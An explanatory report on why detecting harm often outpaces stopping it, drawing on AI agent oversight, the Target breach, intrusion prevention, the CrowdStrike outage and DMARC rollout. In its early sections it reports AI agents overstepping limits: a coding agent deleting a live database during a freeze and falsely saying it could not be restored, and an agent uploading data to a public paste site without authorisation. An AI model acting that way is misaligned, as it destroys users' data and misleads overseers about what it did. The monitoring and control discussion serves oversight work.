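# The gap between detecting harm and stopping it in technology oversight

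## What it takes to detect and what it takes to stop

In technology oversight, detection means noticing that a harmful or forbidden event is happening or is likely, whether through a sensor, a log, a classifier or a person. Intervention means blocking, halting, isolating or reversing the event. A common complaint is that organisations build detection and neglect intervention. The best-known recent form of this complaint concerns AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, often over many steps without anyone approving each one. The data-security company Kiteworks wrote in *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?* that "Most organizations can watch an AI agent misbehave. They cannot stop it." It based this claim on its own survey, *Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2025), in which 58% of respondents reported continuous monitoring and 40% reported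 a kill switch, a prepared way to halt a running system on demand. Kiteworks sells the kind of controls it found missing, but the claim has spread beyond vendors. The market research firm IDC (2026) reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic containment for agents, meaning limits on what an agent can reach or do.

People were making this complaint long before agents existed. In 2013 thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target, even though its security software had raised alarms. In *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014), who had a new company selling incident response at the time, argued that detection systems "only matter if you do something in response to them". The network-monitoring firm Corelight says that customers had earlier asked the makers of intrusion detectors "if you can detect it,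 why can't you prevent it?", and that this led to a market for blocking products. Critics of social media companies make a similar complaint when platforms leave up posts and advertisements that their own classifiers have flagged. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of a 1994 accident by the British safety regulator HSE, lists among the failings too many alarms and attempts to keep running a unit that needed to be shut down.

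### From sensing to recovery

Detecting and stopping a harmful event takes six steps. A sensor has to pick up some trace of the event, and software or a person has to turn that trace into an alert. A person or a rule has to decide that the alert warrants a stop, and has to have the authority to order one. A mechanism then has to carry out the stop. The last step is recovery, which repairs the damage from both the event and the stop. The first two steps are detection and the other four are intervention, and a failure at any step can let the harm through.

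Sensing fails when the instrument gives a wrong or partial picture. At the Milford Haven refinery, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. An AI agent usually records its work in a log of its own reasoning, actions and tool outputs, but *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that such a log does not show what the programs the agent launched did. Alerting fails as easily from too many alarms as from none. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the refinery's operators faced more alarms than they could handle.

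Decision and authority both failed in the Target breach. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) recounts that the detection product FireEye raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed the malware that would carry the data out. The security team did not react. It also had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically, so the software could not stop the attack it had detected. The committee's staff worked from press reports and outside analyses, before Target had finished its own forensic examination. By their chronology, the first of these alerts came on 30 November and the stolen data began to leave on 2 December, which left the team time to act.

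Stopping an agent promptly may not stop the harm. The agent may have handed sub-tasks to other agents, and as Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) puts it, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." The same article treats rollback and quarantine as a control separate from the kill switch, because halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told the user that nobody could restore it. He recovered the data by hand, according to Kiteworks. Other harms cannot be undone. In a case that OpenAI disclosed and *AgentSpy* describes, an agent uploaded data to a public paste site without authorisation, solely to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. Anyone could have copied the data before a stop took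 effect.

### Watching a copy, standing in the path

Blocking is harder than detection largely because a detector can work on a copy of the data, while a blocker has to act on the original. Karen Scarfone and Peter Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2007, describes this difference in network security. A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic, for instance from a spare port on a network switch, while the original travels on to its destination. An inline sensor, like a firewall, sits where all the traffic has to pass through it. A passive sensor cannot reliably stop an attack. It can send forged messages to both ends of a connection to close it, but these often arrive after the attack has succeeded, because the sensor has to recognise the attack first.

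Placement also affects what happens when a sensor is overloaded. A passive sensor drops some of its copies of the traffic and may miss an attack, but users notice nothing. An inline sensor drops or delays the traffic itself, so its owner has to choose in advance whether to let some traffic through unexamined (failing open) or hold it back (failing closed). Failing open can let attacks reach users, and failing closed can cut off legitimate ones. An inline control also has to decide before an action goes ahead, using whatever evidence exists by then, and each harmless event waits while it does so. An analyst reading logs, by contrast, can spend a day on a suspicious pattern and see how it ended. Attacks made of several innocent-looking steps are hard for an inline control to catch because the first step may offer little evidence.

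The damage a faulty detector does depends on how tightly traffic is tied to it, as a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for other firms, shows. Cloudflare runs a module that scores every request for the likelihood that a bot sent it. On 18 November 2025, a change in database permissions filled the module's configuration file with duplicate entries, which pushed the file past a fixed size limit (Cloudflare, 2025). On the newer version of the company's proxy, the software that relays requests, the module crashed and visitors got error pages. Core traffic took about three hours to recover. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots based on the score turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. Customers on the older proxy whose rules ignored the score were unaffected. The remedies Cloudflare listed included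 a wider set of kill switches for its own features.

Software researchers make the same distinction for AI agents. Runtime verification observes and analyses an agent's execution, while runtime enforcement, as *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes it, also controls whether an operation is released. Most tools that record what agents do only observe. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) calls them "inherently retrospective" because they collect data for later inspection and do not affect the agent while it runs. This also makes them easier to install. Logging requires no change of architecture, as Kiteworks notes, but a control that can refuse an operation has to sit between the agent and the database, network or file.

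### The stopping threshold

Even a perfectly placed blocker needs a rule for when to block. Suppose an overseer puts the probability that an event is harmful at *p*. Let *L* be the loss that a stop would avert if the event is harmful, and let *C* be the cost of a false stop, an intervention against something harmless. On average a stop saves *pL* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worth making when

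*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Multiplying out the right-hand side and gathering the terms in *p* gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the stopping threshold. If a false stop is as bad as the harm, so that *C* = *L*, the threshold is 1/2 and the overseer should stop whatever is more likely harmful than not. The threshold rises to 9/10 if a false stop is nine times as bad as the harm, and falls to 1/10 if the harm is nine times as bad as a false stop.

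Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for classifiers in general and illustrated it with card payments. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a payment of $1,000, *L* is $1,020 and *C* is $40, which puts the threshold just under 4%, so the bank should refuse some payments that are very probably legitimate. For a payment of $10, the threshold is about 40%. Doctors reason the same way, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. They may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

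The formula is easy to misuse. It requires an accurate *p*, and Elkan warns that some common classifiers produce probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. *L* also counts only the loss that the stop would still avert, so the threshold rises as the damage accumulates. If a harm would cause nine times the loss of a false stop, the threshold is 10%. Once eight-ninths of the damage is done, *L* equals *C* and the threshold is 50%. Slow responders therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence, but waiting for it delays them further. The formula also doesn't specify whose losses to count. A company that bears the full loss from every false stop but little of the harm will arrive at a much higher threshold than the public would choose for it.

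### Rare harms and false alerts

Overseers tend to overestimate *p*, because harmful events are usually rare. Suppose a system handles a million events a day, of which ten are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises about ten true alerts and about a thousand false ones (0.1% of 999,990), so only about 1% of its alerts are right. By the threshold formula, stopping on every alert is then worthwhile only if the average harm averted is at least about a hundred times the harm done by a false stop.

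Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Catching more intrusions makes much less difference. At the lower false-alarm rate, going from 70% of intrusions caught to 100% raises the share of real alarms only from 58% to 66%. These numbers are assumptions, and Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied instead on studies of power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms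 are false. If that carries over to computer security, teams that ignore alerts have often learned to do so because too many were false.

Small error rates compound for AI agents, since one task can involve hundreds of actions. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses this to argue against monitoring: if a monitor covers 99% of actions, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one action in a hundred escapes it is 63%. The calculation is correct, but it is a weaker argument against monitoring than the paper suggests, because few of the actions that escape are harmful and a blocker with 99% coverage would miss actions at the same rate. False stops compound too. A blocker that wrongly halts one in a thousand harmless actions will interrupt a harmless thousand-action task 63% of the time. People who rely on such an agent for work will be tempted to switch the blocker to monitor-only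 mode, in which it records or alerts but doesn't block.

### Three meanings of the gap

Writers can mean different things by a gap between detecting and stopping. In the surveys of AI agents, it means that fewer organisations have a stopping tool than have a monitoring tool. Some difference is almost inevitable. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), for example, defines a prevention system as software that has all the capabilities of a detection system and can also attempt to stop incidents. Every organisation with such a system therefore has a detector too, while many detectors come without a way to stop incidents, so only the size of the difference is informative. The count also depends on how the tools are classified. Kiteworks classes approval checkpoints as monitoring, although they stop an action until a person consents.

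A gap can also mean that alerts go unanswered. Target owned a product that could delete the malware, so a survey of ownership would have counted it as well equipped, but it didn't respond to the alerts. In other cases the response comes too late, as when forged hang-up messages reach a connection after the attack is over. These problems need different fixes. Buying a kill switch doesn't help a team that has stopped reading its alerts, whereas a diligent team with a slow switch needs a faster one.

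Leaving any of these gaps open may be sensible when false stops are costly. Suppose that, for the detector with ten true alerts and a thousand false ones a day, each false stop costs 1 unit and each harm averted is worth 50. Stopping on every alert saves about 500 units a day and costs 1,000. If a person can check an alert for 0.1 units, checking all of them costs about 100 and still saves close to 500. The better design here is a detector that cannot block automatically and a person who checks its alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* describes a simulation mode in which a blocker only reports what it would have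 blocked, so that administrators can tune it before they let it act.

All of this assumes that the person sees the alert in time to prevent a loss. Target's security team had about two days to act on the alerts. An agent that can delete a database in seconds leaves no time to respond, so the only options are a control already in place to block the deletion or a good backup to restore the data.

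## Network intrusion systems that alert but do not block

An intrusion detection system (IDS) passively monitors network traffic and raises alerts, while an intrusion prevention system (IPS) sits inline and can also block traffic. Corelight's *IDS vs. IPS* dates the first IDS applications to the 1990s and says that many companies run the later IPS products in monitor-only mode, so they raise alerts but don't block anything. Corelight gives no figures for this.

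### The same rule in two positions

An intrusion detection system (IDS) receives a copy of network traffic from a switch port or a tap on the cable. It compares this copy with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. Some systems also compare it with a statistical model of the network's normal traffic.

An intrusion prevention system (IPS) applies the same rules as a detection system, but to the original traffic. LinuxSecurity's *Intrusion Detection Systems vs Prevention Systems Snort Overview* explains the difference using Snort, a free detection engine. A Snort rule starts with an action, followed by a protocol, the source and destination addresses, and the pattern to look for. One example matches any outside request for a web page with a known flaw. If the rule's first word is "alert", Snort records the request, and if it is "drop", Snort discards it. Snort can drop packets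 only if an administrator starts it in inline mode, where packets arrive on one network interface and leave on another after Snort has checked them.

Changing that one word can slow or interrupt traffic. Corelight warns of delays when traffic is heavy or the analysis is complex. A bad rule that used to produce a false alert now cuts off customers. Routine maintenance also becomes risky, because an error in the configuration file can prevent Snort from restarting, which stops traffic unless there is a way around it. LinuxSecurity therefore recommends network cards that let traffic through when the software fails. It also recommends deciding who will be responsible for broken connections before anyone turns on blocking.

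Blocking also requires more knowledge of the systems behind the IPS. The rule about the flawed web page prevents a break-in if the server still has the flaw. If someone has already fixed the server, the rule has no benefit, because the attack would have failed anyway, and it may block legitimate users who have reason to request that page. An IDS with the same out-of-date information would only produce an extra alert.

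Encryption makes it harder to decide which traffic to block because it hides the page address and contents of a request. A rule can match only on the traffic's source, destination and port. An intrusion detection system (IDS) can log an encrypted connection for someone to look at later, but an intrusion prevention system (IPS) has to let it through or cut it off. A rule that drops connections on the standard port for encrypted web traffic will drop many legitimate ones.

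### From monitoring to selective blocking

Teams that eventually turn on blocking tend to do so in stages. They start in monitor-only mode and study what the system would have blocked. They narrow or remove the rules that match legitimate traffic, write exceptions for traffic they trust, and then switch individual rules to blocking while leaving the rest on alert. The security company Trend Micro does part of this work for its customers. It first ships rules for important server applications in "Detect Only" mode, watches them, and converts them to "Prevent" in the next update once it confirms that they raise no false detections.

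Many teams stall early because of the number of alerts. O'Reilly's *Why Most People Shouldn't Run Intrusion Prevention Systems*, a chapter from a book on security myths, says that intrusion detection systems regularly produce more than 10,000 alerts a day, and doubts that they are worth the money for small companies. Axelsson's base-rate argument explains why tuning has to concentrate on false alarms. He compared published results with the rates his argument required and concluded that at least some types of detector were far from meeting them. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks. People were known to grow used to false alarms long before computer networks, and Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice that intruders should target an alarmed building during normal operation, when the guards are used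 to them.

When tuning Snort, the quickest way to silence a rule that keeps interrupting a legitimate service is to exempt that service, but Snort then stops inspecting the service's traffic altogether. LinuxSecurity warns that these exemptions tend to outlast the services they were written for. Tuning can therefore reduce alerts while leaving some routes into the network unmonitored.

The work never quite finishes because the network keeps changing. According to LinuxSecurity, blocking works well only when a team has a full inventory of exposed services, accurate records of which ones have been patched, stable traffic, someone responsible for deciding to roll back, and a willingness to accept that some legitimate traffic will be blocked. A team that lacks any of these has a decent reason to stay with alerts, at least for most of its rules. It then depends on people to read the alerts and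 act on them.

### The Target breach

When thieves entered Target's network in November 2013, its intrusion detection system alerted staff but did not block the attack. The Senate Commerce Committee's analysis traces the entry to a password stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor with remote access to the network for billing and project management. By 30 November the thieves had put malware on most of Target's tills, where it copied card details from memory as customers paid. To get the data out, they installed a second program on a server inside the network, and the alerts that reached Target's staff concerned this program.

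Target's Symantec antivirus software flagged malicious behaviour on the server around 28 November. FireEye issued alerts when the thieves installed three variants of the program on 30 November and when they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. FireEye also identified the outside servers that the data would go to.

A monitoring team in Bangalore saw the FireEye alerts and passed them to Target's headquarters in Minneapolis. Target said its staff evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. If so, staff misjudged the alerts more than they overlooked them. Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes the company as adding that its systems log a "vast number" of events each week.

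FireEye's alerts labelled the threat "malware.binary", a generic name that gave Target's staff no information about what the program did. Two outside consultants told Reuters that security staff don't usually get excited about such labels, and that Target was probably receiving hundreds of these alerts a day. Their figure was an informed guess, and there is no public count to check it against.

Reports differ on why Target had FireEye's automatic deletion switched off. The consultants said the vast majority of FireEye's customers disabled the feature because it sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and halted email and web traffic. CIO's *Major companies, like Target, often fail to act on malware alerts* (2014) says Target had not activated it because the tool, which cost about $1.6 million, was new and untested there. Both could be true, since a team with a new tool would want to see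 its mistakes before trusting it to delete anything. In MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), the security chief of the aircraft maker Bombardier Aerospace, another FireEye customer, said security teams typically want to keep the "last decision point", but warned that they must then find and clean infected computers quickly.

Nobody at Target acted on the alerts until the US Justice Department contacted the company on 12 December. Staff then removed nearly all the malware from the tills within three days. By then, the thieves had sent out some 11 gigabytes of data over about two weeks.

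Automatic deletion might not have ended the attack. It would have removed the program that sent the data out but left the malware on the tills, and the thieves, who had revised their program twice in three days, could have tried another version. The committee's staff also pointed to controls that don't depend on recognising malware. Target could have allowed file transfers only to approved outside servers, which would have stopped an upload to an unknown server in Russia whatever program was sending it. It could also have isolated its payment systems better from the parts of the network that contractors used.

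### What security teams report now

Large companies still mostly leave the decision to people. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) covers practitioners in banking, technology, government and other sectors. Judging by the percentages, there were around 300 respondents, who described their own organisations. The SANS Institute, a security training company, ran the survey, and Rapid7, which sells detection and response products, sponsored it.

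| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect threats with automated tools | 87% | 90% |
| Have partly automated their response | 64% | 66% |
| Have fully automated their response | 16% | 13% |
| Name false positives as a main challenge in detection | 64% | 73% |
| Typically respond to a confirmed threat within seconds | 8% | 3% |
| Typically respond to a confirmed threat within hours | 33% | 38% |

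The size of the gap between detecting and stopping in these answers depends on what counts as automated response. If any automation counts, 79% of organisations have it, 11 points fewer than have automated detection. If only full automation counts, the gap is 77 points. Most organisations have partly automated their response, but the question did not separate software that isolates a computer from software that opens a ticket for an analyst. Lemon suggests that full automation fell because organisations were cautious about false positives and disruption to the business. That is plausible, but a three-point change is within the margin of error for a survey of this size.

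The evidence on false alarms is stronger. In 2025, 62% of respondents said they met false alarms frequently or very frequently, which the questionnaire defined as more than 40%, presumably of alerts. Staff are also short of time and have to work across teams. Skill gaps (56%) and coordination between teams (55%) were the most common difficulties in responding to threats, and 44% of organisations kept detection and response in separate teams. Target's alerts similarly had to pass from a team in Bangalore to one in Minneapolis.

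Estimates of the workload vary enormously. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners by the vendor Prophet Security, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day. If each took ten minutes to check, they would take nearly 17 hours, or about two analysts' full shifts. At that rate, the 10,000 alerts a day in the O'Reilly chapter would occupy more than 200 analysts. No company staffs for that, so companies with that many alerts have to filter them or ignore most of them.

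AI tools are starting to take over some of the filtering. Among the teams in Kohgadai's survey that already run AI in their security operations centre (SOC), the unit that watches for attacks, 72% said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which had 444 respondents working in monitoring or security operations, found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts automatically and pass on the critical ones, reportedly missing few real threats. These tools help a team reach the right alert sooner, but a person or a rule still has to order the attack stopped.

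Few teams judge themselves mainly on how fast they contain incidents. In Crowley's survey, 70% reported the number of incidents handled, the most common measure for ten consecutive years. He recommends measuring the time from detection to containment instead, because the number of incidents can rise when the team improves or when attacks get worse.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Security teams have good reason to worry about outages. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike updated its Falcon software, which runs on customers' computers, and Windows machines that received the update began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

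The damage was out of proportion to that share because many of the machines belonged to companies running critical services. *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500*, an analysis by the insurer Parametrix, estimates the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports Parametrix's average loss as $43.6 million per affected company, with the heaviest losses in health care. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used scans of hospitals' internet-facing systems and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) immediately after the update. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

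The fault was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained new matching rules for a type of attack that abuses communication between Windows programs. These rules were defined with 21 input values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules, and those used in the company's tests, accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon had never had to read a value there. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a particular value. When Falcon tried to read the missing 21st input, it read past the end of its data and crashed.

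In an ordinary program, such an error would have closed only that program. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash takes down the whole computer. CrowdStrike says it works in the kernel because this lets the software see activity across the whole system and block malicious processes and files before they can act.

The outage is evidence about the risk of software with deep privileges, whether or not that software blocks attacks. It was not a false stop, because Falcon had not mistaken anything harmless for an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Customers can choose whether Falcon observes, detects or prevents, but the crash happened in the component that reads the rules, so those who had chosen detection alone would probably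 have suffered it too. An IDS reading a copy of the traffic could have failed in the same way without crashing anyone's computer.

CrowdStrike added the missing checks and began releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. It also let customers choose where and when to install them. These changes should catch most faults of this kind early, but some machines will wait longer for protection against a new attack, the delay that rapid updates were supposed to avoid.

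### Detections that earned automatic action

Despite these costs, a good deal of security software does block. Palo Alto Networks' *Modern Malware and the Balance Between IDS and IPS* (2012) claimed that the "vast majority" of enterprises had by then adopted an IPS or a prevention approach. It said that early detectors were often too slow to sit in the path of traffic and made too many mistakes, but that both problems had eased as the products matured. This seems to contradict Corelight's remark that many such systems run in detection-only mode. Neither company published a count, and both have products to sell, blocking firewalls for Palo Alto Networks and passive monitoring for Corelight. Both claims could also be true, since a company can set a few dozen of its IPS rules to block and leave thousands on alert. Corelight also notes that blocking functions have increasingly moved into firewalls,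 so a company with no separate IPS may still be blocking attacks.

Trend Micro's practice shows most clearly how a vendor decides when a detection should trigger automatic blocking. Most of its server rules must go through a period without false detections before they block. This gives the company evidence that a match very probably means an attack. Rules for important, high-risk vulnerabilities are an exception and block from the day they ship. The expected loss from an attack on these vulnerabilities is so large that weaker evidence is enough to meet the stopping threshold.

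Blocking can also be justified when it is easy to undo. Security software on individual computers, known as endpoint detection and response, can kill a single process or refuse to save a single file. Many of these products can also isolate a computer by cutting all of its network connections except the one to the security team, which can then examine the machine and release it. Customers can set some products to do this automatically. Isolating an office laptop by mistake interrupts one employee's work for part of a morning, whereas a bad rule on an inline IPS can cut off everyone behind it. Isolating a hospital's records server would be far more disruptive, so a sensible policy treats the server and the laptop differently even when the evidence of an attack is identical. In Lemon's survey, 89% of respondents used endpoint tools in responding to threats, but he did not ask how many let the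 software isolate a machine without approval.

New attacks are the hardest to stop automatically because a detector has no track record with them. In 2012, Palo Alto Networks complained that newer malware was pushing security teams back to detection after they had spent years moving toward prevention. Target's staff faced this problem a year later, when they received a FireEye alert that labeled the malware only as some kind of malicious program.

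## Email forgery rules: reporting compared with rejection

There is no public count of how many intrusion prevention systems run in monitor-only mode. The choice between monitoring and blocking is easier to measure for forged email, because the owners of internet domains publish it. They do so through DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance), a standard for telling other organisations' mail servers how to handle messages that fail a forgery check.

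### One word in a public record

The original email system did not verify senders, so anyone could put a bank's address in the "From" line. Two later systems let a receiving server check. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the owner's servers add a digital signature to each message. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains that both leave gaps. SPF checks an address that mail servers exchange during delivery, which can differ from the one the reader sees. A missing DKIM signature may mean that the message is forged or that the sender doesn't use DKIM. Under a third system, DMARC, a message passes only if at least one of the two checks succeeds for a domain that matches the visible "From" address.

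The owner's instructions for messages that fail are a line of text in the domain name system, the internet's public directory. CISA's *BOD 18-01*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives this example:

`v=DMARC1; p=none; rua=mailto:reports@example.gov;`

The first item identifies the standard, the middle one sets the policy, and the last gives an address for reports, which participating mail providers usually send once a day. With "p=none", a forged message reaches the reader as it would without DMARC, and the owner learns of it afterwards from the reports. With "quarantine", the message should go to the spam folder. With "reject", the receiving server should refuse the message, so the reader never sees it. The owner continues to receive reports under all three policies.

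Unlike a company that runs an intrusion prevention system, the domain owner doesn't operate the machine that blocks messages. It buys no equipment and slows none of its own traffic, but it depends on other organizations to apply its policy. The current version of the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* by Herr and Levine (2026), leaves the final decision to the receiving server. It forbids receivers to reject a message solely because the owner's policy is "reject". Without other evidence, a receiver should treat the message as suspicious instead. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers take such care. DMARC also doesn't stop forgers who register a similar-looking domain or put a false name beside their own address.

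### Finding every legitimate sender

A large organisation rarely sends all its mail from its own servers. Outside services may send its payslips, invoices and newsletters, and a department may have hired one without telling the IT staff. Until the organisation adds such a service to its SPF list or sets up matching DKIM signatures, the service's messages fail DMARC as forgeries do. They still arrive under "p=none", but under "p=reject" the receiving server bounces or silently discards them.

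The reports help an owner find these services before it starts blocking mail. They show which servers sent mail in the domain's name and whether the messages passed. But they list forgers and forgotten contractors together, in a format better suited to software than to people, and someone has to tell them apart. Herr and Levine warn that this can take many months, depending on how often the organisation sends mail. A contractor that sends tax forms once a year may not appear in the reports until that mailing.

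Even a complete inventory doesn't protect mail that other people pass on. When a university forwards a graduate's mail to a private address, the message arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the original sender's SPF list. Mailing lists often alter a message's subject or text, which breaks its DKIM signature. If a receiving server rejects messages from a mailing list, the list's software may treat the recipients' addresses as dead and unsubscribe them. Herr and Levine therefore advise against "p=reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. Owners of such domains who want it anyway should first spend at least a month at "none" and another at "quarantine". Mailing lists can now avoid most of the damage because their software can replace the "From" address with one that passes, a workaround Herr and Levine call far from ideal.

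The email administrators studied in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) worried most about losing real mail. When a domain owner rejects real mail by mistake, it loses its own invoices and customer notices, while the losses from a forgery often fall on whoever believes it. According to APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), the FBI received 21,489 complaints in 2023 about business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier, with losses of $2.9 billion. Blocking forgeries of exact domain names would have prevented only some of these losses. If a domain sends no mail at all, every message in its name is a forgery, so the owner can reject everything once it has confirmed that no forgotten service uses the domain.

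Owners of active domains can move from monitoring to rejection gradually. The version of DMARC in force until 2026 let them apply a policy to a percentage of failing messages. CISA repeats a 13-stage rollout suggested by Google, which starts with monitoring all messages, then quarantines 1% of failing messages, and ends with rejecting all of them. The 2026 version replaces the percentage setting with a test flag, which asks receivers to apply the next less strict policy.

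### How many domains enforce

Two surveys of popular websites, nine years apart, show that publishing and enforcing email forgery rules both became more common. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) examined the million most popular domains on the Alexa ranking in January 2017. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* used a snapshot of the similar Tranco ranking from 18 July 2026. APNIC's article summarises a broader scan of 280.3 million active domains.

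| Date | Domains examined | Publish a DMARC policy | Share of publishers that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Alexa top million | 3.1% | 24% |
| 2023 | 280.3 million active domains | 5–6% | 44.5% |
| July 2026 | Tranco top million | 45.8% | 46.9% |

Enforcement here means a policy of "quarantine" or "reject"; Berezin also required the policy to apply to all failing messages. The measured rate of enforcement varies considerably with the sample. APNIC's authors found that 32% of policy publishers enforced in 2022, while *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) put the share at 48% in its set of registered domains.

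Among popular domains that publish a DMARC policy, the share that enforces it has roughly doubled since 2017. The number enforcing has grown about thirtyfold, from about 7,300 of the top million domains in 2017 to about 215,000 in 2026. Länge and colleagues conclude that enforcement hadn't risen, citing a 2021 finding that almost 75% of DMARC records were set to "p=none" and a 2025 finding that fewer than 20% of domains had an effective policy. But the 2025 figure appears to be a share of all domains, only about half of which published a policy. If so, the share of publishing domains that enforced could have been close to 40%, up from about 25%.

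Many domains at "p=none" are not really monitoring either. Berezin found that the most common record, on 58,064 domains, contained only the version and "p=none", with no address for reports. Another 32,682 had the same text without the final semicolon. Together they make up a fifth of all publishers. Their owners neither block forgeries nor receive DMARC reports about them, so counting them as organisations that can detect forgeries but not stop them would overstate what they can detect.

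Monitoring also leads to blocking less often than the standard's designers hoped. In APNIC's comparison of 2022 with 2023, new adopters accounted for most of the shift towards stricter policies, and existing owners seldom changed theirs. Of the domains that went from "none" to "reject", 70% had no address for aggregate reports in 2022. Some of these may send no mail and so had little to check. The others took the risk without the evidence that monitoring would have given them, while many owners who collected reports kept their existing policies. Some 29,000 records gave a placeholder such as "address@yourdomain.com" for their reports, presumably copied from an unedited example.

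### A duty to reject by a deadline

On 16 October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01 to civilian federal agencies. Agencies had 90 days to publish at least "p=none" with an address for reports, and one year to reach "p=reject" on every domain they had registered and every host that sent mail. According to CISA's guidance, "p=none" doesn't delay or stop forged mail and should only be temporary. Agencies had to submit a plan within 30 days and then report progress every month until they finished. DHS checked their progress by scanning the domains itself. The directive set no penalty for missing the deadline.

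The email-security company Agari found that about 18% of federal domains had a DMARC policy when the directive came out and fewer than 10% were rejecting, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption*. Three companies that sell DMARC services counted again around the deadline a year later:

- Agari found that 85% of domains had a policy and at least 74% were rejecting. Its September report had covered 1,144 domains, according to Fortra.
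- Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* put publication at 74% and compliance at 60.5% of 1,311 domains, counting SPF as well as DMARC.
- Valimail's *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow* put compliance at 57% of 1,315 domains, up from 50% at the start of the month.

The figures differ partly because they use different lists of domains, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if none of the domains missing from Agari's list rejected forged mail, Agari's count of rejecting domains would still be about 64% of Valimail's total. By any of these counts, most federal domains were rejecting forged mail after a year, but a large minority had missed the deadline. The Washington Examiner opinion article *DHS must hold agencies accountable for failure to comply with email security* reported that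 13 of 25 White House domains had no DMARC policy.

Agencies continued to make progress after the deadline. *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, used DHS scans from May 2019 and found that each of the directive's email and web requirements was met on between about 83% and 99% of domains. Rejection was one of those requirements, so at least about 83% of domains had met it. GAO also found that only 6 of 83 agencies had met every requirement on every domain. That figure is a poor measure of DMARC because the directive also covered website encryption, and more than 50 agencies depended on email suppliers that wouldn't let them turn off an outdated cipher. Many agencies did struggle with DMARC's complexity, and DHS provided training. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption eventually passed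 99%, though a domain can adopt DMARC without rejecting any email.

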